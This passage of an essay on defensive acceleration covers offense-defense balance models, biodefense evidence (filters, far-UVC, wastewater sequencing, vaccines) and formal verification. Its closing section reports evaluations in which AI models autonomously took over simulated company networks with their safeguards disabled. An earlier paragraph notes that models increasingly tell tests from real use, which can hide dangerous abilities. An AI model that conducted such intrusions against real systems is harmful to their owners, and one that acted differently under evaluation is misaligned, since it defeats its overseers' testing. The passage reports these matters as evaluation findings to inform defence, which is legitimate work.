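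Suppose a new scanner doubles both sides' effort. If both sides were at 2, the number of flaws the attacker can use rises from 1.6 to 2.4, so the scanner helps attackers. If both were at 4, the number falls from 2.4 to 1.6, so the same scanner helps defenders. The outcome depends on how much effort the two sides were already making, so nobody could predict it by inspecting the scanner alone.

The model makes two strong assumptions. The first is that no new flaws are added during the search. In practice programmers keep introducing them, so defenders must find flaws faster than they are added. The second is that attackers and defenders search independently. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favors the defender because the defender can repair any flaw that both have found.

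The result also depends on defenders searching for flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects to applying it to ordinary companies because many may not invest in the search. In the example, if the attacker's effort doubles from 4 to 8 while the defender's stays at 4, the attacker's usable flaws double from 2.4 to 4.8.

Repair tools are easier to classify than tools that search for flaws, because an attacker has little use for fixing a target's software. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who can spend on finding flaws and on responding faster after a break-in. When attacks are very cheap, the best plan puts all the additional investment into response. Compared with having a fixed repair speed, this plan cuts the defender's expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 and total cost from 6.57 to 4.10, in the model's units.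 Faster repair also makes attackers less willing to invest, which lowers the probability of a break-in.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in land war. An attacker can mass troops at one weak point, but a border has a limited length, so a defender with enough troops can hold all of it densely. In 1940 the German army took advantage of a gap in France's fortifications along its eastern frontier, and cost seems to have been a significant reason for the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defense might have fared notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

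The pattern requires a limited number of openings that a defender can eventually cover, and missile defense probably lacks this. Suppose each interceptor has an even chance of stopping its target and the defender fires two at each incoming missile. A quarter of the missiles get through, so if the attacker fires 10, an average of 2.5 arrive. If both sides multiply their stocks by ten, an average of 25 arrive. To bring that back down to 2.5, the defender would need six interceptors for each missile, which is thirty times its original stock, while the attacker has only multiplied its own by ten. The defender also can't keep adding interceptors without limit, because they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that larger numbers probably favor attack at every scale.

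Drone swarms fall in between. Defending drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, so they might eventually saturate the air around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growing swarms to help attackers at first, and think a later shift toward defense is plausible but far from certain.

Their result makes the first premise harder to satisfy than Buterin's chart of domains suggests. People can often see what a technology does, but to classify it as defensive or offensive, they also have to forecast how much both sides will spend on it.

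### Many balances

The Course Correct goes further and denies that there is a single offense-defense balance to shift. The raiding model showed that the odds vary with the attacker and the target, but they also vary with the objective. In the essay's example, Countryland must spend three times as much as Nationplace to seize half of Nationplace's territory, but need only match its spending to seize all of it, because a small population cannot defend everywhere. A modest improvement in Nationplace's defenses might then lead Countryland to attempt total conquest instead of partial conquest.

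Two rivals also have two balances between them, one for each possible attacker, and the essay multiplies them. Before the wall, the balance is 3:1 when Countryland attacks and 1:6 when Nationplace does. The product, 3 × 1/6, is one half, and a result below 1 means that both countries do better by attacking than by defending. By this measure, Countryland must improve its balance as defender from 1:6 to better than 1:3 to remove the incentive to strike first. A smaller improvement costs money without removing that incentive.

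*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because small armies are enough to deter attack. They do worse when offense has a large advantage, because war is likely, though the wars tend to be short and small. They do worst in between, where deterrence takes huge armies and the wars that still happen are large. If the real world resembles this model, a technology that only partly reduces a large offensive advantage could leave both states worse off.

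Garfinkel and Dafoe accept much of the premise here, and prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, defined for particular actors, objectives and forms of conflict. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) gives the most direct reply. It argues that the term can refer to stability, damage, coercion or mere difficulty, that asking which side is ahead is probably not very useful, and that the goal is to push toward defense either way. This answers the complaint that nobody can measure the balance, but it does not help with a technology that pushes one conflict toward defense and another toward attack, as Countryland's wall does.

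Buterin argues instead that strong defenses in one domain can make up for weak ones in another. He says in the same interview that cannons made castles useless, but that it isn't clear physical warfare as a whole favors attack more than it did a thousand years ago. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that secure computers do not stop a plague, and that nuclear weapons make physical warfare hugely favorable to attack. The objection holds for attackers who can choose their method, because they will choose the one with the weakest defense. Buterin's argument works only for attacks that must pass through several domains, such as stealing pathogen designs by first breaking into a laboratory's computers.

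Another way around the objection is to pick the conflict that matters most. Corsi and colleagues treat society as a whole as the defender and ask whether a technology makes it safer. This is reasonable for terrorism and crime, and The Course Correct agrees that the defender is obvious when a lone attacker releases a disease. But this approach does not identify the defender in conflicts between states, where each side believes it is defending itself.

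### When the technology is AI

General-purpose AI is the hardest technology to classify as defensive or offensive, because the same ability can often be used to protect or to harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that advances in AI's scientific abilities have increased concern about biological weapons. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. Testing has also become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until after release.

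Corsi and colleagues regard AI systems as generally neutral between attack and defense, and list six factors that tip them one way or the other:

- the system's raw capability, both its range and its depth in particular fields;
- who can get access to it, and under what controls;
- how easily people can modify it or transfer its knowledge to another system;
- how its developers release it and how it spreads;
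- the safeguards around it;
- the society that receives it, including its laws and international tensions.

A system that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly capable in one field, and people can use it to discover treatments or to design harmful agents. Its capability alone does not determine which use will spread. Most of the other factors are decisions that developers and governments make after the research is done, so whoever funds the research is also betting on those decisions.

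The same paper argues that attackers often have a natural advantage, because exploiting one existing weakness takes less coordination than building a comprehensive defense. This is a reason to doubt that speeding up AI in general will help defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar distinction in policy, proposing to spread dual-use technologies widely if they favor defense and to restrict those that favor attack and could cause a catastrophe.

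### Tools that are hard to turn around

Buterin wants tools that are "naturally more effective" at building and protecting than at destroying, so that safety doesn't depend on the good side, or a good AI, being in charge. This is close to the definition by shared effect, because it assumes bad actors will have the tools too. He doesn't claim that every technology has a fixed place on the chart.

It also explains Buterin's wariness of military technology. He is not a pacifist about Ukraine. ZN.UA's *The shield must be cheaper than the sword* reports that on the day of the full-scale invasion he called it a crime against the Ukrainian and Russian peoples, and added that Ethereum was neutral but he was not. Still, he warns that an engineer may start building weapons because of the war in Ukraine and find a year later that something completely different is happening in Gaza. He doubts that anyone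 can pick one power and trust it to remain both good and dominant. He also thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and expects governments to exempt their own forces from safety rules. The drawback of his caution is that some of the weapons he would avoid have protected people under attack.

Passive defenses avoid much of this trouble. A passive defense, such as an air filter or a village's own solar panels, protects people by being in place, without identifying or striking an enemy. Such defenses are hard to repurpose for attack, and they work equally well against accidents. They can still help an aggressor, though, because a country that can feed and power itself through a long war has less to fear from starting one.

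### A test for funders

A funder can put these points together by asking four questions about a proposed technology:

1. Who would attack whom, by what method and for what gain?
2. Would that attack pay less than it does now if both sides had the technology and spent as much on it as they probably will?
3. Would it still pay no more than now if the attacker got the technology first?
4. How much would the technology shelter someone from the consequences of an attack that it does not stop?

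Air filters do well on all four tests. An attacker could use them to protect its own population from a bioweapon, but filters in the target's buildings weaken the same attack. Tools that repair software also do well. A vaccine passes if its makers publish it and fails if one government keeps it secret. Encryption makes stealing data less rewarding even when the thieves have encryption too, but it loses some credit because it also hides the plans of attacks it cannot prevent. A vulnerability scanner passes only where defenders will search thoroughly and fix what they find.

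The test excludes attack drones, regardless of who buys them, and missile shields of the kind Reagan wanted. It cannot classify general-purpose AI because nobody can answer the first question for a system with so many uses, so a funder would have to judge each application separately. The test also counts against some defenses that save lives. Interceptors that protect a city from rockets do badly on the last question because a government whose cities are safe from rockets can send tanks across a border at less risk, and interceptors do not stop tanks.

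## Biodefense

Infectious disease is the field where the case for d/acc is easiest to put into numbers. The main one is the reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. An outbreak grows while this number is above 1 and dies out once it stays below 1. Suppose a new disease starts at 3, and people have two independent measures that each prevent 45 percent of transmission:

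3 × (1 − 0.45) × (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.9

With only one measure, each case still causes an average of 1.65 more, so the outbreak keeps growing. With both, a thousand cases cause about 900 more, those cause about 820, and the disease dies out after roughly 11,000 cases in all.

Buterin uses this kind of arithmetic in his imagined outbreak of 2042. Most people in the story rely on filtered air and do nothing else at first. They also have devices that test the air for the virus, and 60 percent of them put on a mask if the device beeps and stay home after a positive test. If these precautions stop three quarters of the infections these people would have passed on, they cut transmission by 45 percent (0.6 × 0.75), and air cleaning has to provide the other 45 percent. The outbreak ends in two months, and Buterin credits the air filters and the precautions rather than the vaccine, although the instructions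 for making one were due within weeks.

### Filters

Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air. Filters clean the air already in the room by passing it through a dense mat of fibers that traps particles. Engineers compare the two in air changes per hour, where one air change is a volume of clean air equal to the volume of the room. Ventilation and filters can be enough in a quiet office. But in classrooms, gyms and restaurants, meeting ASHRAE 241, a recent standard for limiting airborne infection, would take impractically high ventilation rates, according to *A Blueprint for Far-UVC Use in Sustainable Air Disinfection* (2025).

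The best trial of air filters did not show that they reduce respiratory infections. Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, randomly assigned English care homes to receive portable filters in bedrooms and shared rooms or to continue as usual. The main analysis covered 91 homes and 1,158 residents, each followed for one winter. Residents with filters averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, compared with 1.04 for those without. After adjustment, the rate with filters was 0.92 times the rate without (95 percent confidence interval 0.64 to 1.33). The data are therefore compatible with a useful reduction of a quarter, no effect, or some harm, but a 45 percent reduction falls outside the interval.

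The filters may have been too weak. To keep noise and drafts tolerable, the researchers ran the bedroom units on their quietest setting, which delivered 60 cubic meters of clean air an hour. In a bedroom of 35 cubic meters, a plausible size, that is fewer than two air changes an hour, while US health authorities recommend at least five for workplaces. Joseph Allen, who studies exposure to pollutants at Harvard, objected in CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* that it is unclear how often the filters were running. Staff reported that the typical bedroom filter was in use on 97 percent of days, but no researcher visited to check. Hay replied that the trial measured what filters achieve in real care homes, where it is difficult to keep equipment working.

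The trial provides little evidence about what very clean air could do, but good evidence about what ordinary filters achieve when people buy them and put up with the noise. A smaller trial, *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care*, was also inconclusive. Of its 135 residents, 25 percent fell ill with purifiers and 34 percent without, a difference that chance could explain.

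Hay and colleagues estimate that 15 filters would cost about £10,275 per care home over five years, or £154 million for all care homes in England. That would be a low price for protection against a pandemic if the filters worked, so cost is not the main obstacle.

### Ultraviolet light

Ultraviolet light can clean air without a strong fan. In 1940 William and Mildred Wells protected schoolchildren in Philadelphia from a measles epidemic by installing ultraviolet lamps in classrooms, as The New York Times' *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026) recounts. Conventional germicidal lamps can hurt skin and eyes, so installers enclose them or aim them at the upper part of the room, and the air has to circulate past them.

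In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025) tested conventional lamps in four Australian care homes. They divided each home into two matched zones, ran the lamps in one zone for six weeks, waited two weeks and then swapped the zones, for seven cycles over 110 weeks. The infection rate with the lamps on was 0.91 times the rate with them off, with a confidence interval of 0.77 to 1.09, so the result is consistent with no effect. A second analysis, which followed the running total of infections over the whole period, found 12.2 percent fewer infections per week, a statistically significant reduction. But the researchers added that analysis after the pandemic forced them to extend the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

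Far-ultraviolet light (far-UVC), which has a wavelength of around 222 nanometers, disables microbes but does not penetrate deeply into living tissue, according to Drexel University's *Drexel Study Offers Design Tools for Safer Indoor Air*. This makes it a candidate for lighting a whole room while people are in it. In a room-sized chamber, far-UVC lamps reduced airborne bacteria by 98.4 percent, equivalent to 184 air changes an hour, according to Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*. Columbia University's *New Type of Ultraviolet Light Makes Indoor Air as Safe as Outdoors* reports that the lamps did this within five minutes and held the level low while the experimenters kept spraying bacteria into the room.

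Evidence from occupied buildings is much weaker. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, compared ten Danish care homes without lamps to one with lamps in its common rooms and another with lamps in both common rooms and bedrooms. Over six months, the rate of infections that needed hospital treatment was 88 percent lower in the home with lamps only in common rooms, but 31 percent lower in the home that also had them in bedrooms, and chance could explain the smaller difference. If the lamps were responsible, the home with lamps in more rooms should have done at least as well. The researchers did not assign the homes at random, and staff cleaned the common rooms daily in the home with lamps only there, but weekly in the home with lamps in both. The count also included urinary tract infections, many of which come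 from a patient's own bacteria. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the lamps' manufacturer. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary and ask for a randomized trial.

Better trials are under way. In France, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* uses 848 devices in 12 nursing homes. Some have hidden filters that block the ultraviolet light, so residents and staff cannot tell which devices work. The trial's second and last winter period ended in April 2026. A Canadian trial, *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, compares far-UVC lamps with identical lamps that emit only visible light.

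Such trials have come late partly because nobody had a strong reason to pay for them. An article in Works in Progress points out that anyone may sell a far-UVC lamp without proving that it prevents disease, and that a manufacturer that paid for the proof would help its competitors as much as itself. The article's author works for Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that published a research plan in March 2025 to fill this gap.

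By late 2026, air cleaning on the scale Buterin imagines had reached the stage of prototypes and planned pilots. The US health research agency ARPA-H is spending $150 million on BREATHE, a program to develop building controls that monitor indoor air and respond before people are exposed. According to ARPA-H, the program's teams showed working prototypes nine months after receiving their awards. In Canada, CHAIR's *Canadian Hospitals Prepare to Test the Final Step in Engineered Infection Prevention* (2026) announced letters of intent for pilots of upper-room ultraviolet devices in hospitals in Winnipeg and British Columbia.

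### Testing the 45 percent assumption

*Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?* reports an estimate by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge that germicidal light can reduce airborne transmission of disease by 30 to 75 percent. Cutting transmission by 45 percent across a whole society is therefore possible but difficult. Even with a 75 percent reduction wherever lamps are installed, they would have to cover the places where 60 percent of transmission happens (0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45), and people infect one another at home, where few would install them.

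The measures also have to be independent. Hay and colleagues suggest that their filters may have failed because residents mostly infect one another by touch or at close range, before a filter can catch anything. Suppose half of all transmission travels across rooms and the other half passes between people close together. A filter or a lamp that removes 90 percent of the cross-room half cuts total transmission by 45 percent on its own. Installing both still leaves the close-range half untouched, so the reproduction number falls only from 3 to 3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1), or about 1.5.

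| Measures in place | Reproduction number | New cases in the tenth round, from one case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 59,000 |
| One that cuts 45% | 1.65 | 150 |
| Two independent ones that each cut 45% | 0.9 | fewer than 1 |
| Two that each cut 45%, both only across rooms | 1.5 | 64 |
| Two independent ones that cut 8% and 9% | 2.5 | 10,000 |

The last row uses the central estimates from the English filter trial and the Australian lamp trial. The row is a rough guide, since residents also caught infections from people and places the devices didn't reach, and a cut in infections over a winter is not the same as a cut in the reproduction number. But if the real effects are that small, it would take about a dozen such measures to bring the reproduction number from 3 to below 1.

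The table also shows that imperfect layers are useful. Two overlapping measures do not stop the outbreak, but by the tenth round they have made it almost a thousand times smaller. They give people more time to respond, and they work best alongside a measure that acts at another point in the chain, such as a mask or an early warning.

### Early warning from sewage

Infected people shed traces of many pathogens, often before they see a doctor, and one sewage sample covers everyone upstream. *Leveraging wastewater sequencing to strengthen global public health surveillance* explains that the usual laboratory tests are very sensitive but detect only known targets. Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in the sample, so it can detect a pathogen that nobody thought to look for.

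A new pathogen would be hard to detect in sewage because it would make up a tiny part of it. Kohle, Petersen and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how abundant bacteria must be in sewage for sequencing to detect them, in *Metagenomic analysis of sewage for surveillance of bacterial pathogens*. They flushed ten trillion harmless bacteria down a toilet in a district of 36,000 people, sampled the inflow of the treatment plant for seven hours, and repeated the experiment a week later. They say no earlier study had demonstrated the method's sensitivity to bacteria in sewage.

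Sensitivity matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. A detection system ten times as sensitive finds an outbreak when it is a tenth of the size. If the reproduction number is 3 and each round of infection takes five days, detection comes about ten days earlier. If cleaner air has already reduced the reproduction number to 1.5, it comes four weeks earlier. An air filter too weak to stop a disease can therefore still make detection more useful.

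In 2025 the method was still mostly a research tool. *Advances in Wastewater-Based Epidemiology for Pandemic Surveillance* cites its cost as a limit on wider use, and *Can Wastewater Surveillance Enhance Genomic Tracking of Climate-Driven Pathogens?* reports that it is hard to standardize and that background material can hide the pathogen. In *American Biodefense*, Friedrichs (2026) writes that Congress and the administration still need to modernize surveillance in the United States.

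### Masks and respirators

A respirator is a close-fitting mask that filters the air its wearer breathes in. It works at close range, where room filters and lamps do little, and it protects the wearer even if nobody else cooperates.

The largest mask trial of the Covid pandemic tested cloth and surgical masks, which leak more than respirators do. Jason Abaluck and colleagues gave out free masks and promoted them in half of 600 villages in Bangladesh, with more than 340,000 adults taking part. The share of people wearing a mask properly rose from 13 to 42 percent, and symptomatic infections confirmed by blood test fell by about 9 percent. Most people in the villages that received masks still didn't wear them properly, so the result understates how much a mask helps someone who does. If the effect grew in proportion to use, universal wearing would cut these infections by about a third, though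 the trial did not test this.

A country with no stockpile of respirators would probably take months to get them to its essential workers, while refitting its buildings would take years. A stockpile is therefore the more realistic defense against an outbreak in the near future, but it works only if someone distributes the respirators and people agree to wear them.

### Vaccines and the race against a new disease

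A vaccine platform is a manufacturing method that stays the same from one disease to the next. To adapt a messenger RNA vaccine to a new disease, the maker changes only the genetic instructions that tell the body's cells which piece of the virus to produce. Pfizer and BioNTech tested their Covid vaccine in 2020 on about 43,000 people, half of whom received a placebo. Eight people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group developed Covid, an efficacy of 95 percent.

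That vaccine won its first authorization about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus. Design took little of that time. Moderna settled on the design of its own vaccine within days of seeing the sequence. The rest of the time went mainly to testing and manufacture, where open publication helps less. In 2020 a group of scientists called RaDVaC published instructions for a nasal Covid vaccine and took it themselves, but there were too few volunteers to show whether it prevented illness. In January 2025 Buterin reported progress on open-source vaccines that outsiders can verify. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense also aims to "advance defensive acceleration in biology", as quoted in The Course Correct.

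Developers can't design a vaccine against a new disease until the disease is known. Suppose they could then deliver one in 100 days, about a third of the time they needed for Covid. If each round of infection takes five days, the disease would go through twenty rounds before the vaccine arrived. Starting from one case, with a reproduction number of 3, the twentieth round would in theory contain 3.5 billion new cases, so the disease would have run out of people to infect by then. With a reproduction number of 1.5, the twentieth round would contain about 3,300 new cases.

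Air cleaning and respirators avoid this race. A filter traps particles regardless of which microbe they carry, and it can already be running when an outbreak begins. Microbes differ somewhat in how easily ultraviolet light disables them, but the lamps don't have to be redesigned for each one. The head start that a new pathogen gives its inventor over the makers of vaccines and drugs therefore doesn't help against a building that already has clean air.

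### The attacker's advantages

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that biology favors attack. Cures are slow and complex to develop, and many viruses still have none. Pathogens also copy themselves, so a small release can do worldwide damage before any countermeasure is ready. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarizes a 2025 report in which Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the research institute RAND reach the same conclusion. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also thinks attack has the advantage, though he thinks future technology could conceivably reverse this.

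AI may add to the imbalance by making expertise easier to obtain. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer models have since overtaken, did better than 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In another study they cite, only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. They report substantial uncertainty about how much this raises the danger, because an attacker would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill.

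*The Defender's Advantage*, by aghuff, takes the opposite view. An attacker must succeed at one specific thing in secret, while defenders can work in the open. aghuff argues that synthetic biology also lets defenders move faster than the attacker, if they have good governance and funding. This seems right for vaccine design, where AI should help defenders as well. It is less convincing for the months that follow, because trials have to wait for participants to respond to the vaccine and factories have to fill the vials.

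The argument that biology favors attackers is strongest for defenses that can't be prepared until the threat appears. Bengio and colleagues think that reducing indoor transmission, developing antivirals that work against many viruses, and improving laboratory safety could probably reduce biological risks at least partly, whether or not AI is involved. A country with clean air in most of its buildings and a stockpile of respirators would have defenses in place before a threat appeared. No country has done this yet, and the trials in care homes leave real doubt about how much cleaning the air would help, so for now biology probably does favor attackers.

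Even a complete set of these layers would leave gaps. Clean indoor air does little to stop diseases that spread by touch, food, water or insects. Friedrichs notes that biological threats can also affect agriculture, and respirators are impractical for cattle. Poorer countries may get the equipment last, and an outbreak that keeps growing there will keep spreading to other countries.

### What protection changes for an attacker

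A government that threatens to release a disease unless its neighbor gives up territory fits the raiding model well. The threat works only if the neighbor believes the disease would spread. If the neighbor's defenses could hold the reproduction number below 1, it could refuse, and the government would gain nothing from an expensive and dangerous weapon. Others would then have less reason to copy it. For this to work, the defenses have to protect the target, not only the attacker's own people.

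Attackers who want only destruction are harder to discourage, because even a small chance of causing great harm may seem worth pursuing. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had already tried and failed to use biological weapons, and those failures did not end its violence. Aum only partly fits this description, since its leaders also hoped to disrupt a police investigation, and better air filters would not have changed that motive.

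Selection has little effect on groups like this. They don't live on the proceeds of their attacks, so they lose no income when an attack fails. They are also too few for their share of the population to decline gradually, and police usually remove them. Imitation might still matter, because a spectacular attack attracts followers and a failed one should attract fewer. But if clean air stops an outbreak after a few dozen cases, it could look like an ordinary cluster of illness, and potential imitators wouldn't be discouraged because they wouldn't know an attack had failed.

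The layers can still protect people from attackers they do not deter. At a reproduction number of 0.9, each person infected at the start leads to about ten cases in total, counting the first, whereas an unchecked disease could infect most of the world. An attacker who knew this might turn to explosives, which can kill many people but do not spread. The world would then be much safer from catastrophe, but just as many people would want to cause one.

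## Formal verification and software security

Software gives defenders an opportunity that biology does not. A program is a finite text with an exact meaning, so people can sometimes prove that it will never do a particular harmful thing, whatever an attacker tries. Formal verification means writing such a proof and having a computer check it. Unlike most defenses, a correct proof does not weaken as attackers get better.

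### How a proof about a program works

Verification involves a specification, a program, a proof and a checker. The specification states in a formal language what the program must do or must never do. The proof is a chain of logical steps showing that the program meets the specification. The checker is a separate program that rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

If a program stores a list of n entries, such as temperature measurements, their positions run from 0 to n − 1, and the computer's memory may hold unrelated data right after the last entry. A program that reads position n can therefore pick up that data, which might be a password. Heartbleed, a flaw of this general kind disclosed in 2014, let outsiders read passwords and keys from the memory of many web servers.

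The program is four lines long:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    read entry i
    i = i + 1
```

The specification requires that 0 ≤ i < n whenever the program reads entry i. A programmer could test this on lists of every length up to a thousand and still know nothing for certain about a list of 1,001. A proof covers all lengths at once. It uses a statement that is true every time the program arrives at the "while" line, and here 0 ≤ i ≤ n will do:

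1. At the start i is 0, and no list has fewer than 0 entries, so the statement is true.
2. The program reads an entry only if i < n. Since i is also at least 0, the read is within the list.
3. The program then adds 1 to i. Because i was below n, it is now at most n, so the statement is true again when the program returns to the "while" line.

If the programmer had typed i ≤ n by mistake, the second step would have to derive i < n from i ≤ n. That fails when i equals n, so the checker would reject the proof, and the failed step would show the programmer where the bug is.

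Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, because the checker examines every step. This makes proof writing unusually suitable for AI. A faulty proof from a model wastes some computing time but does not get a faulty program accepted.

### The labor of proving

The best-known verified system is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls memory and keeps other programs from interfering with one another. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a proof that seL4's code does what its specification requires. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof had about 200,000. The work took about 20 person-years, nearly half of it spent on tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

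That is 23 lines of proof for each line of code, and about 435 lines of verified code per person-year. The Linux kernel has around 40 million lines, and its programmers change it every day. Verifying it at the same rate would take more than 90,000 person-years.

Verifiers have therefore picked small programs that a lot of other software depends on. If a kernel reliably keeps programs apart, a flaw in a photo viewer does not expose a banking app. Compilers, which translate what programmers write into instructions for the machine, are another good choice. Researchers at the University of Utah reported in 2011 that they had tested compilers on huge numbers of random programs and found more than 300 previously unknown bugs, but none in the verified parts of the CompCert compiler.

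AI models can now write long machine-checked proofs, which used to be the main work in verifying software. This reduction in work makes larger programs worth verifying. The Ethereum Foundation, for instance, has a project to verify the programs that would let computers on its network check a batch of transactions without repeating them. But a person still has to decide what each program should do, and this gets harder as programs do more. Nobody has a formal definition of a good email program, for example, although a rule such as "never read past the end of the list" takes only one line to state.

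### What a proof leaves out

A verified program can still go wrong, as the list program shows. Its specification forbids reading past the end of the list but does not require a correct result, so a program that reads nothing would satisfy it. The proof assumes that n is the real length of the list. If another part of the software supplies a list of five entries and a length of eight, the verified program will read three entries past the end. The proof also assumes that the hardware works, but a memory fault could change i just after the program has compared it with n.

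Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for such failures in practice. A distributed system runs on several servers that keep copies of the same data and follow a set of rules, called a protocol, to stay in agreement. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reading the code of three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and testing it with faulty networks and disks, and they found 16 bugs.

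| Where the bugs were | Number | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported that any program had passed |
| Specifications and checks | 2 | A specification let one request take effect twice |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

The tool bug appeared when the component that searches for proofs crashed. Another component did not detect the crash and reported success, so the tool would have accepted a program containing a false assertion.

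The specification bug is harder to judge. If a request to pay ten dollars reaches a server twice, the customer should pay only once. IronFleet had code to ensure this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not consider it a bug, because they understood the promised property differently. A proof cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides accept that the program meets its specification.

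The table's count of zero protocol bugs is good evidence for verification, because Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for such bugs. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used, unverified distributed systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the overall bug counts, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Three prototypes are also a small sample. Still, verification removed the bugs where developers applied it, and most of the remaining ones were in a few hundred lines of code at the edges. That is little code to search, and a set of tests that the researchers built for it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

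Many projects verify only a design. Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses, has a formal specification of its core, but most programmers who use Raft implement it by hand. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, warns that such code is only as solid as its author's assumptions. It still considers a formal specification a great starting point, and thinks programmers would make vastly more mistakes without one.

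### Attackers and defenders with the same models

Formally verified code makes up a tiny part of the software in use. The security of the rest depends on whether attackers or defenders find the flaws first and what they do next, and both can now use AI to search.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model for cybersecurity at the time, and limited access to selected organizations so that they could repair their software before others had a comparable model. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this arrangement, Project Glasswing, a "differential access program". The program closely follows differential technology development, but it is not very decentralized, because a company decided who would receive protection first.

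*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) assesses what Mythos Preview added by separating discovery, which is finding a flaw, from exploit development, which is turning a known flaw into a working attack. On a combined index of about fifteen tests, which mostly measure exploit development, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

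The gain in discovery was less clear. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and people who search much more will find more flaws with any decent tool. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at discovery, and that the new one helped mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

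Part of that help came from skill at exploit development, because a working exploit shows that a suspected flaw is real. This offensive skill therefore saves defenders time too, though it saves attackers more, since attackers need a working exploit while defenders need only a convincing reason to fix the code.

Tests on whole networks show faster progress. The British government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and has models try to take them over without human help. The institute reported that in April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps.

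Eight months later, the institute announced a much stronger result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is its hardest network, with better security controls and no planted way in. Both OpenAI models took it over in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

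The test conditions favored the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, a setup error gave the models a head start, and no security team was watching. The results therefore show what an attacker could do with a stolen model, a model whose safeguards had been bypassed, or a future freely downloadable model that was equally capable. They do not show that an ordinary customer could take over a company with the public version, or that an alert security team would fail to stop the attack.

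Being able to watch the network is one of a defender's main advantages. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a paper from April 2025, collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Attackers choose the target and the moment, and need to succeed only once. Defenders design the network, can observe what happens inside it and can prepare to recover. The paper concludes that AI will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, with no single answer overall. Zero Energy tested the attackers' advantages more fully than the defenders'.

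Results on real software are mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real systems without planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category. The Next Web reports in *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* that the consulting firm Booz Allen tested nine leading models on a genuine flaw in a large software library, and all nine failed, though they did almost perfectly on a planted flaw. A single real flaw is weak evidence, but it suggests that tests with planted flaws overstate how well models find flaws.

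OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Before releasing Astra, the company said it could not rule out this rating.

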